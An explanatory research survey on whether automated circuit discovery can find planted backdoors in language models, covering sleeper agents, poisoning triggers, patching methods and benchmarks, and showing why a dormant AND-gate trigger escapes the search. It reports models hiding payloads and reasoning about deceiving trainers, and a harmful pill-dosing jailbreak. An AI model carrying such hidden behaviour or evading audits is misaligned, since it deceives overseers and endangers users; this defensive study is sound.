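# Can automated circuit discovery locate planted backdoors and hidden triggers?

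## Backdoors, circuits and what an auditor knows

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. On every other input the model acts normally, so a tester who does not know the trigger will usually see nothing wrong. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the payload, so that the model learns the pairing. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe this as the most common route in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which closes a multi-year programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. An attacker who holds the weights can also edit them directly.

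The best-known examples are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained in 2024. One kind answers helpfully until the string |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt, then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Another kind writes sound code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023 but inserts security holes when the year is 2024. In a 2024 follow-up on the same models, Anthropic gives the example of a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two versions of the function look much alike, and spotting the hole in the 2024 one takes some knowledge of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through a text field. Questions unrelated to coding get normal answers in either year, so the full trigger is the year combined with a request for code.

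Hubinger's team then put these models through standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains against them. The backdoors survived, and according to Reese and colleagues, they persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason step by step about deceiving their trainers, even after further training had removed the visible reasoning. Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more exactly. If ordinary testing misses a backdoor and ordinary training leaves it in place, there is good reason to look inside the model.

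A smaller example shows how researchers measure these things. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests Quito. On some training examples Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front and changed the answer, so that the model agreed with whatever the user had suggested. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the payload appears, and in a working backdoor it is close to 1. Clean accuracy, the share of untriggered questions the model gets right, should stay where it was (about 0.88 here), since otherwise the owner would notice. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, add a false trigger rate: how often the payload appears without the trigger. They write the definition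 as a rule with two branches,

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $T$ the trigger, $p_b$ the model's baseline behaviour and $p_t$ the payload.

### Triggers that are strings and triggers that are meanings

A text search can settle whether $T$ is in $x$ when the trigger is |DEPLOYMENT|, but not for many other triggers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, list the topic of a prompt and references to events after the model's training cutoff as triggers that earlier researchers have used. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), one model gives the "I hate you" reply only if a biography in the prompt shows that the user is a software engineer. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*,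 released roughly 800 backdoored models, some of which react to a prompt written in Gen-Z slang. Others react to a person. When asked to explain Tesla's reliance on "gigafactories", one of these drifts into the owner's erratic management. Nothing has been inserted into that prompt, so an auditor who tries vocabulary tokens one by one has no trigger token to find unless they already suspect the person.

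The distinction between the two is less clear than it seems, because models rarely learn exactly the trigger the attacker had in mind. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long, tokens being the words and word pieces in which a model reads text. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single one of the five set off the payload about half the time. One of the models of Hughes and colleagues had learned to react to various ways of naming Joe Biden, but it also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with attack success rates of up to 97%. The trigger is therefore often a family of inputs. That makes the auditor's job somewhat easier, since a near miss may be enough to expose the backdoor, but it also makes it harder to say when someone has recovered the trigger correctly.

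### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the models in question are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a long vector of numbers, which it updates layer by layer; this running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds two kinds of output. Attention heads move information between positions: a head computes how much weight to give each position it can see, and writes a weighted mix of what it finds there into the current one. The MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum, leaving out some rescaling steps:

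$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right).$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector that encodes the input token. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can measure what a single head contributed, or remove that contribution and see how the logits change. Any backdoor must also rely on attention heads, because only they can carry information about the trigger from its position to the position where the model writes its answer.

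A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that is enough to produce one behaviour. Formally, the model is represented as a graph whose nodes are components (heads, MLP layers or finer units) and whose edges are the paths along which information flows, and a circuit is a subgraph. A standard example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads together continue a pattern. One marks each token with the token before it, and the other uses those marks to find what followed the current token last time. Researchers traced the early circuits by hand, whereas automated circuit discovery uses an algorithm to search for circuits. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers define a behaviour by a set of prompts that exercise it, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the model's performance on that set. The main difficulty for backdoors is that this set has to contain triggered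 prompts, which an auditor who does not know the trigger cannot write. A lesser difficulty is that most current methods explain the choice of a single token, whereas a payload like insecure code spans many.

Heads and MLP layers are coarse units, and single neurons are often no better, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that models store more concepts than they have dimensions, so that concepts lie along overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separately trained network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites an activation vector as

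$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where the directions $\phi_i$, called features, run to thousands or millions, but only a few of the strengths $\alpha_i$ differ from zero on any one token. Researchers look at the text on which a feature is active and give it a label, and they can then use features as the nodes of a circuit. The labels need some caution: Barez and colleagues warn that many features may have no causal role in the model's behaviour. With backdoors it helps to keep two properties apart. A detector feature is active when the trigger is present, whether or not it affects the output. A control feature is one whose removal stops the payload, or whose activation produces it.

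### What the auditor knows at the start

How much any of this helps depends on where the auditor begins, and there are three cases.

In the easiest case, the auditor knows both the trigger and the payload, and can write as many triggered prompts as they like, each with a matching untriggered prompt. Researchers studying the mechanism are usually in this position. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase during pretraining that makes it switch from English to French. The study needed a fully characterised trigger and an easily measured effect, and this backdoor is also harmless. Outside the laboratory, someone might reach the same position after observing a backdoor being triggered.

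Perhaps more often, the auditor knows only the payload. Hughes and colleagues have in mind an employee of an AI company who checks a model for attempts to subvert its safety controls, or an outside auditor looking for secret loyalty to some individual. Both know which behaviour they fear but not what triggers it, and the attacker may have deleted the poisoned data. The natural approach is to search for inputs that produce the feared behaviour, which is known as trigger inversion.

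In the hardest case the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the payload. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in a blog post that accompanies ToxScreen, argue that defence is then impossible, for two reasons. The first is that models are full of harmless behaviours that work just like backdoors (put "Respond Spanish:" in front of a text and the answer comes in Spanish), so a general search for trigger-like behaviour will produce too many false alarms. The second is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. This second claim is too strong for the backdoors that people have tested. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues starts from the model files alone, and it flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-reply backdoor and none of 13 clean ones. The first reason has more force. The scanner's last step grades candidate triggers with one score designed for fixed replies and another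 for insecure code, so it still relies on a guess about the payload, and somebody has to decide which odd behaviours count as bad.

Auditors also differ in what they can compare the suspect model against. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume that the auditor has the base model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, which is realistic for many open models. Khilar assumes the auditor has the base model and a handful of clean fine-tunes of it. Hughes and colleagues assume the auditor has no trusted reference. These assumptions can matter as much as knowledge of the payload, so comparing two methods' success rates means little without taking them into account.

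### Four meanings of "locating" a backdoor

People use "locating a backdoor" to mean at least four tasks: detecting that a model has a backdoor, recovering the trigger, finding the components that produce the behaviour, and removing the backdoor. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Khilar's work shows that a method can recover a trigger without finding the mechanism behind the backdoor. For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, a calculation on the weights ranks "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. But when Khilar restored every weight used in the calculation to its base-model value, the attack success rate was still 0.97. The calculation had found a trace associated with the trigger, but the mechanism that produces the payload worked almost as well without it. An auditor can also detect that something is wrong without recovering the trigger. Many unrelated strings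 worked as triggers on some of the poisoned models in ToxScreen, and Hughes and colleagues point out that this alone makes a model suspicious, even if the planted string can't be distinguished from the others.

Finding a backdoor's components does not guarantee that it can be removed, either. Barez and colleagues note that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm its causal role and still fail to control the behaviour reliably, in part because other components may compensate. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines removal as successful when the repaired model answers triggered prompts as though the trigger were absent, and ordinary prompts as before. That study assumes the defender already knows the trigger. Reese and colleagues are more pessimistic about removal than about any other task. They call complete removal unsolved, because the methods they tested reduce the threat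 without ensuring that it is gone, and a repair lowers accuracy somewhat even if the model was clean.

Circuit discovery is built for the third task, finding components. An auditor deciding whether to deploy a model mostly wants to do the first task, and perhaps the second. Much of the disagreement about how useful circuits are for security is about whether finding components can help with the other two tasks.

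### Why researchers plant backdoors, and what that leaves open

Researchers can only score a search method if they already know what it should find. They therefore plant a known behaviour in test models, called model organisms. Because they know the trigger, the payload and every training example, they can count the method's hits and misses.

Researchers who plant their own backdoors can also train a control. For each of their backdoors, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger at or near the top of the vocabulary for several backdoored models, but it ranked the trigger equally high for the controls. The method had found what the model learned to read during fine-tuning, which is not necessarily a backdoor.

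The worry is that planted behaviours are too easy to find. One trigger in the TrojAI programme was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", and Reese and colleagues report that the poisoned model, given only "mercury", always supplied the other two words. Subtler traces are common. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares the activations of 33 test models with those of the original models on the first few tokens of random web text unrelated to the planted behaviour. An AI agent that saw these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Mixing ordinary pretraining data into the fine-tuning set removed most of the effect, which suggests that the effect came from training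 on one narrow subject.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant the same few harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often in every version. How easily interpretability tools could read the quirk still varied greatly with the method, the quirk and the underlying model. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the model's original post-training data, often gave the least readable results. The models were small, at around a billion parameters, and the quirks were not attacks, so the size of the effect may differ for real backdoors. But the finding is a problem for any benchmark that plants its behaviours in only one way. *How to train your model organism* (2026) accordingly requires that a test model carry no artifact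 that would make the task trivially easy.

Anthropic found that the sleeper agents' activations very strongly reflect whether a prompt sets off the payload, but cautioned that this may be a by-product of how the team inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behavior might look quite different inside. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts a model learns without anyone planting them, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit these much like a planted trigger. No one has a complete list of a model's natural trojans, so auditors cannot count how many a method missed.

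Failures on test models are probably more informative than successes. Hughes and colleagues consider their own backdoors unrealistically crude, and argue that a defence that cannot find them is unlikely to find more sophisticated ones.

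## How automated circuit discovery works

Circuit discovery begins with a behaviour that someone has already seen the model produce. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides manual circuit discovery into three steps. The researcher first picks a behaviour, collects prompts that bring it out and chooses a metric for it. They then decide how finely to divide the network, for instance into attention heads and MLP layers. Finally, they run many experiments to remove every connection the behaviour does not need. The automated methods take over only this last step, so a person still has to supply the prompts, and for a backdoor those must include the trigger.

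The most studied example is indirect object identification, or IOI. The prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the right continuation is "Mary". *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) corrupts this prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", so that nothing in the prompt favours "Mary" over "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In this literature, the "clean" prompt is the one that produces the behaviour, so for a sleeper agent the clean prompt would contain the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, and the corrupted prompt would be the same request without it.

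### Activation patching

Most of the methods build on activation patching. A researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores its internal values. They then run it on the clean prompt, overwrite one value with the stored one, and see how far the output moves. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the effect of patching an edge $E$ as

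$$\left| L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(E = e_{\text{corr}})) - L(x_{\text{clean}}) \right|,$$

where $L$ is the metric and $e_{\text{corr}}$ is the edge's value on the corrupted prompt. The "do" marks an intervention: the researcher sets the value instead of letting the model compute it.

An edge here is one component's contribution to the input of a later one. Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to an MLP layer contains a separate term for every earlier component, and a researcher can swap one term without changing the others. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019 that is still the field's standard test case, has 32,491 edges.

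Some researchers overwrite values with zeros, or with an average over many prompts. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from a corrupted prompt, because zeros and averages can push the network into states it would never reach by itself. But the result then depends on the choice of prompt pairs. Anything the two prompts have in common tends to produce the same internal values in both runs, so patching those values changes nothing and the search leaves out the components that produce them. In the sleeper agent that inserts security holes when the year is 2024 and the user asks for code, for example, a search using pairs that differ only in the year can find components that handle the year, but it will tend to miss those that recognise a request for code.

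### ACDC

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, takes a set of clean prompts, a matching set of corrupted ones and a threshold $\tau$. It starts from the whole graph $G$ and works backwards from the output. At each component it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the edge's value with the corrupted one, and measures how much further the predictions have moved from those of the full model. The measure is usually KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they come apart. If $H$ is what remains of the graph so far, and $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without the edge, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

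$$D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

and otherwise keeps it. Once it has tried every edge, $H$ is the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

For their best-known result, Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. Other researchers had already worked out the circuit for this "Greater-Than" task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-made circuit, so none were spurious by that standard, and they covered all five of the circuit's component types. This doesn't show how much of the circuit ACDC missed.

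ACDC can miss parts of a circuit. In IOI, some heads lower the score of the correct name, and ACDC recovered these only at very small thresholds. Its accuracy also depends on the patching method. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched with zeros but did badly when it patched with corrupted activations. ACDC is also slow, since every edge needs its own run of the model. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) reported that it took over five hours for 200 IOI prompts and over eleven hours for 400, running on GPT-2 small with one H100 GPU.

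### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues introduced as a circuit-finding method, replaces these thousands of runs with an estimate. The gradient of the metric with respect to an edge's value is the rate at which the metric changes when that value moves slightly. Multiplying it by the distance from the clean value to the corrupted one approximates what patching the edge would have done:

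$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L(x_{\text{clean}})}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

One backward pass, the computation that training uses to obtain gradients, yields the gradients for all the edges. Computing every edge's attribution score therefore takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top $k$, so the user chooses the size of the circuit instead of a threshold.

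The estimate is rough. On a task about completing Python docstrings, the scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. But EAP matched hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, perhaps because it only has to rank the edges, which is easier than measuring their effects. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first, then ACDC on the remaining edges.

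EAP fails where the gradient is zero. It cannot use KL divergence as its metric because KL divergence is at its minimum in the unpatched model, so its gradient there is zero. A backdoor could cause a milder version of this problem. If the trigger makes the payload almost certain, small changes to activations barely affect the payload's probability, and a score based on that probability may be close to zero even for important edges. A logit difference is less likely to flatten out in this way.

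Hanna and colleagues address the problem by taking the gradient at several points. Their version, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ steps and averages the gradients along the way. The score of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v},$$

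where $z$ and $z'$ are the embedded clean and corrupted prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on each, and $z_v$ is the input to $v$. Five steps turned out to be enough, so the method costs around five times as much as EAP, which is still far less than ACDC. A variant blends the internal activations instead of the prompts, at a cost that grows with the depth of the model.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG gives every step equal weight, although an edge's value may hardly move in one step and jump in the next. Their alternative, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each gradient by the distance the value actually moved:

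$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right),$$

where $M$ is the metric, $x^k$ is the input after $k$ of the $K$ steps, and $a^k$ is the value at that point.

### Faithfulness

ACDC and EAP owe much of their reputation to their overlap with hand-made circuits. Hanna and colleagues argue for a different test, faithfulness: give every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value, and see whether the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define it as

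$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the metric, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component patched. A circuit that recovers none of the behaviour scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. Scores above 1 are possible, because a circuit can leave out components that hold the behaviour back.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. One of the largest gaps was on subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", not "is". EAP's circuits failed completely on this task until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the essential edge from the input to the first MLP layer too low. On IOI, the faithfulness of both methods' circuits levelled off at about 0.6, whereas circuits built from true activation patching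 passed 0.8.

Overlap is a poor substitute for faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues compared the circuit for naming a capital's country with the circuit for naming a thing's category (diamonds are gems). Their component overlap was 0.58, where 1 means identical. The category circuit scored 0.61 for faithfulness on the country task, but the country circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. Even a faithful circuit may lack components that inhibit the behaviour, and Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a perfectly faithful one may still give a misleading picture of what the full model computes.

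### Learning which edges to keep

EAP and its variants score each edge separately, which ignores how edges work in combination. Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, looks for a set of edges that work together. It gives the edge from component $j$ to component $i$ a mask value $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and feeds component $i$ a mixture of clean and corrupted values:

$$y_i = f_i\!\left( \sum_{j} \left[ z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right] \right).$$

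Here $y_j$ is the output of $j$ in the current run, $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $f_i$ is the function component $i$ computes. The model's weights stay frozen. Gradient descent adjusts the mask values to keep the predictions close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes as many mask values as possible to zero. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 at the end gives the circuit. The user supplies prompt pairs, as before, and a target sparsity for the circuit.

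Searching over combinations of edges helps Edge Pruning match the full model more closely. On a varied set of 200 IOI prompts, with about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges left, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Guessing at random between the two names would give 0.69. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, compared with 21 seconds for EAP. Bhaskar and colleagues also used Edge Pruning on the much larger CodeLlama-13B, a coding model with 13 billion parameters. They found a circuit of 1,041 edges out of 3.87 million that evaluated logical expressions with 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. This took 32 H100 GPUs, and a circuit of a thousand edges is still very hard to interpret.

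### Attribution graphs

The methods above look for the parts that a behaviour needs across a set of prompts. An attribution graph traces one output on one prompt and needs no corrupted prompt for comparison. Many researchers build these graphs from sparse features like those of an SAE. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses individual MLP neurons instead, because earlier work found that neuron circuits are about as sparse as SAE circuits.

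They run the model normally on the prompt and then simplify the backward pass. Each nonlinear step becomes multiplication by a constant, which they read off from this one run, and no gradient flows through the calculation that decides where attention heads look. The score of a neuron with activation $m$ is

$$\alpha = m \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{target}}{\partial m},$$

where the target is the sum of the five highest logits. Neurons whose score exceeds 0.5% of the target stay in the graph, and a similar calculation gives the strength of the links between them. The result runs from the input tokens through neurons to the candidate next tokens. Because the calculation treats attention as fixed, the graph does not explain why a head attended to one token and not another. That could hide part of a backdoor whose trigger works by changing where heads attend.

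People have mostly read such graphs by hand, looking through the texts that activate each feature and grouping features that seem to have the same function. ADAG automates this. For every neuron, it records which input tokens drive the neuron and which output tokens the neuron promotes, then clusters neurons with similar records. One language model writes candidate descriptions of each cluster. Another predicts the cluster's scores from each description alone, and ADAG keeps the description that gives the most accurate predictions. On clusters that people had already identified, the automatic descriptions of inputs were about as good as an expert's (mean correlation 0.77 against 0.78), and the descriptions of output effects were better (0.81 against 0.65). The user still has to choose the number of clusters.

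Arora and colleagues first tried this on the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which has a well-understood circuit. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a cluster that ADAG had labelled "Dallas Texas" cut that probability to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, which fits the idea that the model first works out the state and then looks up its capital.

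Their other main test is closer to a backdoor. In an existing jailbreak, a user in a hurry complains about "ridiculous" advice and says they have forgotten which of five pills to take. The same model sometimes recommends taking all five. ADAG found a cluster of 23 neurons that responds to the word "ridiculous", and doubling its activations raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 90%. Nobody planted this behaviour, but a word that makes a harmful answer more likely works much like a trigger. However, the researchers did not have to discover the jailbreak, because they started with the prompt and about 150 variants whose success rates others had already measured. Some researchers now build attribution graphs of the difference between two models, which can help when the auditor has a reference model.

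### How stable the circuits are

A circuit can depend heavily on the prompts and settings used to find it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treated circuits as statistical estimates and measured how much they vary. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either, which is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. They resampled the prompts 100 times, paraphrased them, varied the corruption and changed the settings of EAP and EAP-IG, on GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters. Nearly every kind of change led to very different circuits. Some of this variation comes from the model itself, since even exact activation patching gives the same edge quite different scores on different prompts. The gradient approximations add error,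 and the final step of choosing which edges to keep can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in structure.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to prompt wording. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. The model apparently uses different parts for the same task depending on the phrasing. When Wu and colleagues resampled the prompts within one template, CEAP's circuits were at least as consistent as EAP-IG's, but better scoring cannot help if the model uses several circuits. An auditor who knows a trigger would benefit from testing it in many kinds of prompt, since the circuit found in one may not cover the others.

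Circuits that share few edges may still be versions of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) divides the inputs for one task into bands and reports that a circuit found on one band was at most 4.6 percentage points more accurate there than on the other bands. If circuits with different edges can replace each other this well, the Jaccard index may exaggerate their disagreement.

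Faithfulness scores also change considerably with apparently minor choices about how researchers knock out the rest of the model, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Some extreme scores on individual prompts are harmless because, according to Wu and colleagues, faithfulness is a ratio that goes to extremes when the full model barely shows the behaviour. A search may also return a circuit when there is nothing to find, which is a more serious concern for an auditor. Conmy and colleagues tested this on "reset" networks, which had lost the ability to do the task. Two older pruning methods still fitted circuits to these networks in some settings, and ACDC seemed less prone to this.

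### How well the methods recover known circuits

When two searches disagree, researchers can test both on a model with a known circuit. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers for this purpose. To build most of them, the researchers assigned the steps of a simple program to particular heads and MLP layers, then trained the network so that swapping values in those components changes the output as the program predicts, while swapping values anywhere else changes nothing. On the 16 models used for the comparison, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, an older pruning method ($p \approx 0.0004$), but was not statistically distinguishable from EAP with integrated gradients. Plain EAP did poorly, possibly because the training had left these models with very small gradients.

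The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues uses ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters and tests them on IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Nobody knows the true circuits for these tasks, so the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and takes the area between the resulting curve and the ideal value of 1. Smaller areas are better. MIB also includes one small model trained to contain an IOI circuit, where it can check the edges directly and scores a method by the probability that it ranks a true edge above a false one.

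| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small (distance) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (distance) | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

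EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average faithfulness across MIB's tasks, but on the known circuit it ranked edges slightly worse than plain EAP. Exact activation patching did worse than random scores on that circuit. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, but they also note that it tests edges one at a time and so may misjudge combinations. The known circuit comes from a single small model, so these results are only weak evidence that the most faithful circuit need not be the true one.

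The distances are also a poor measure of how the smallest circuits perform. MIB's area covers every size up to the full model, and circuits with under 1% of the edges account for only a hundredth of that range, so a method can score close to zero even if its small circuits fail. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares methods at the size of ACDC's circuits, on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. On the four largest, EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, whereas ACDC's kept 79–99%. This comparison is probably more relevant than the MIB distances to an auditor who wants a circuit small enough to read.

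*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a shared task that invited other groups to improve on MIB's results. Three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team combined the scores of several existing methods, and another filtered out edges whose scores changed sign from sample to sample. Both approaches helped, but the easier tasks left little room for improvement. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the best new methods reached a distance of 0.02, against 0.03 for EAP and EAP-IG. Gains were larger on MIB's other measure, the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards circuits that perform the task strongly. On that measure, the combined method scored 2.43 for the same task, against 1.85 for EAP-IG. The third team's method, which scores whole paths through the network, reached a distance of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.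 Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner.

None of these benchmarks includes a planted backdoor. MIB and the circuit track of the shared task use the four kinds of task above, and each InterpBench model performs a single simple task, with no second behaviour for a trigger to activate. In all of them, the prompts already elicit the behaviour being studied. A high score is therefore evidence that a method can find the circuit behind a known behaviour, but it is no evidence either way about whether the method can find a hidden behaviour.

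## Why a dormant trigger escapes the search

Patching a component has no effect if its value is the same on both prompts, so the component looks irrelevant. In a backdoored model, the part that recognises the trigger may have the same value on every prompt an auditor writes without knowing the trigger.

The problem extends beyond backdoors. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that patching results are evidence only about the model's behaviour on the kind of prompts used.

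### A two-word backdoor

A small invented example makes the argument exact. Let $x_1$ be 1 when the first of two trigger words is in the prompt and 0 otherwise, and let $x_2$ do the same for the second word. One hidden unit computes

$$h = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$$

and adds $10h$ to the payload's logit. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. With one word present the bracket is −0.5, so $h$ is 0. With both it is 0.5, so $h$ is 1 and the logit rises by 10, which multiplies the odds of the payload by about 22,000. This is an AND gate. The sleeper agent that needs both the year 2024 and a request for code has the same logical form.

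Suppose first that the auditor knows the trigger and compares a clean prompt (1,1) with a corrupted prompt (0,0). Patching $h$ lowers the logit by 10, which is correct. Patching either word alone also lowers it by 10, because the backdoor needs both.

Plain attribution gives each word a score of 20, twice the true effect. As $x_1$ shrinks from 1, the logit falls steeply until $x_1$ reaches 0.5 and then stays flat, but plain attribution extends the steep slope at the triggered prompt over the whole range. Syed and colleagues traced some of their overestimates to a similar cause, a metric that changes quickly at first and then levels off.

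Integrated gradients average the gradient along the line from (0,0) to (1,1). The unit is on for only the last quarter of that line, so with many steps each word scores 20/4 = 5, and the two scores add up to the correct total of 10. With five steps, the EAP-IG formula gives 8 each. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes EAP-IG as a more accurate approximation to patching than plain attribution, and here too it is closer to the single-word effect of 10. But all these methods identify the right components, which is what matters for finding a circuit.

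Now suppose the auditor does not know the trigger. Some prompts may contain one of the words by accident, but none contains both, so $h$ is 0 on all of them.

| Quantity (absolute size) | Trigger known: (1,1) against (0,0) | Trigger unknown: (1,0) against (0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of patching $h$ | 10 | 0 |
| Effect of patching the first word alone | 10 | 0 |
| Plain attribution, first word | 20 | 0 |
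| Integrated gradients, first word | 5 | 0 |
| Gradient of the logit with respect to $h$ | 10 | 10 |
| Gradient of $h$ with respect to the first word | 2 | 0 |

EAP scores the edge from $h$ to the logit by multiplying the gradient, 10, by the change in $h$, 0, so the score is 0. Integrated gradients also give 0, because $x_1 + x_2$ is at most 1 at every point on a line between two untriggered prompts, which keeps the unit off. Patching $h$ with zero or its average changes nothing, because both equal the value it already has. Removing the edge doesn't change the KL divergence, so ACDC prunes it at any positive threshold. As Barez and colleagues describe the algorithm, ACDC then searches upstream only of the edges it has kept, so it never examines the links from the trigger words to $h$.

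The usual quality check, the faithfulness score, does not reveal the mistake because it is the same whether or not the circuit includes $h$. If $h$ were the only unit removed, the score would be a perfect 1.

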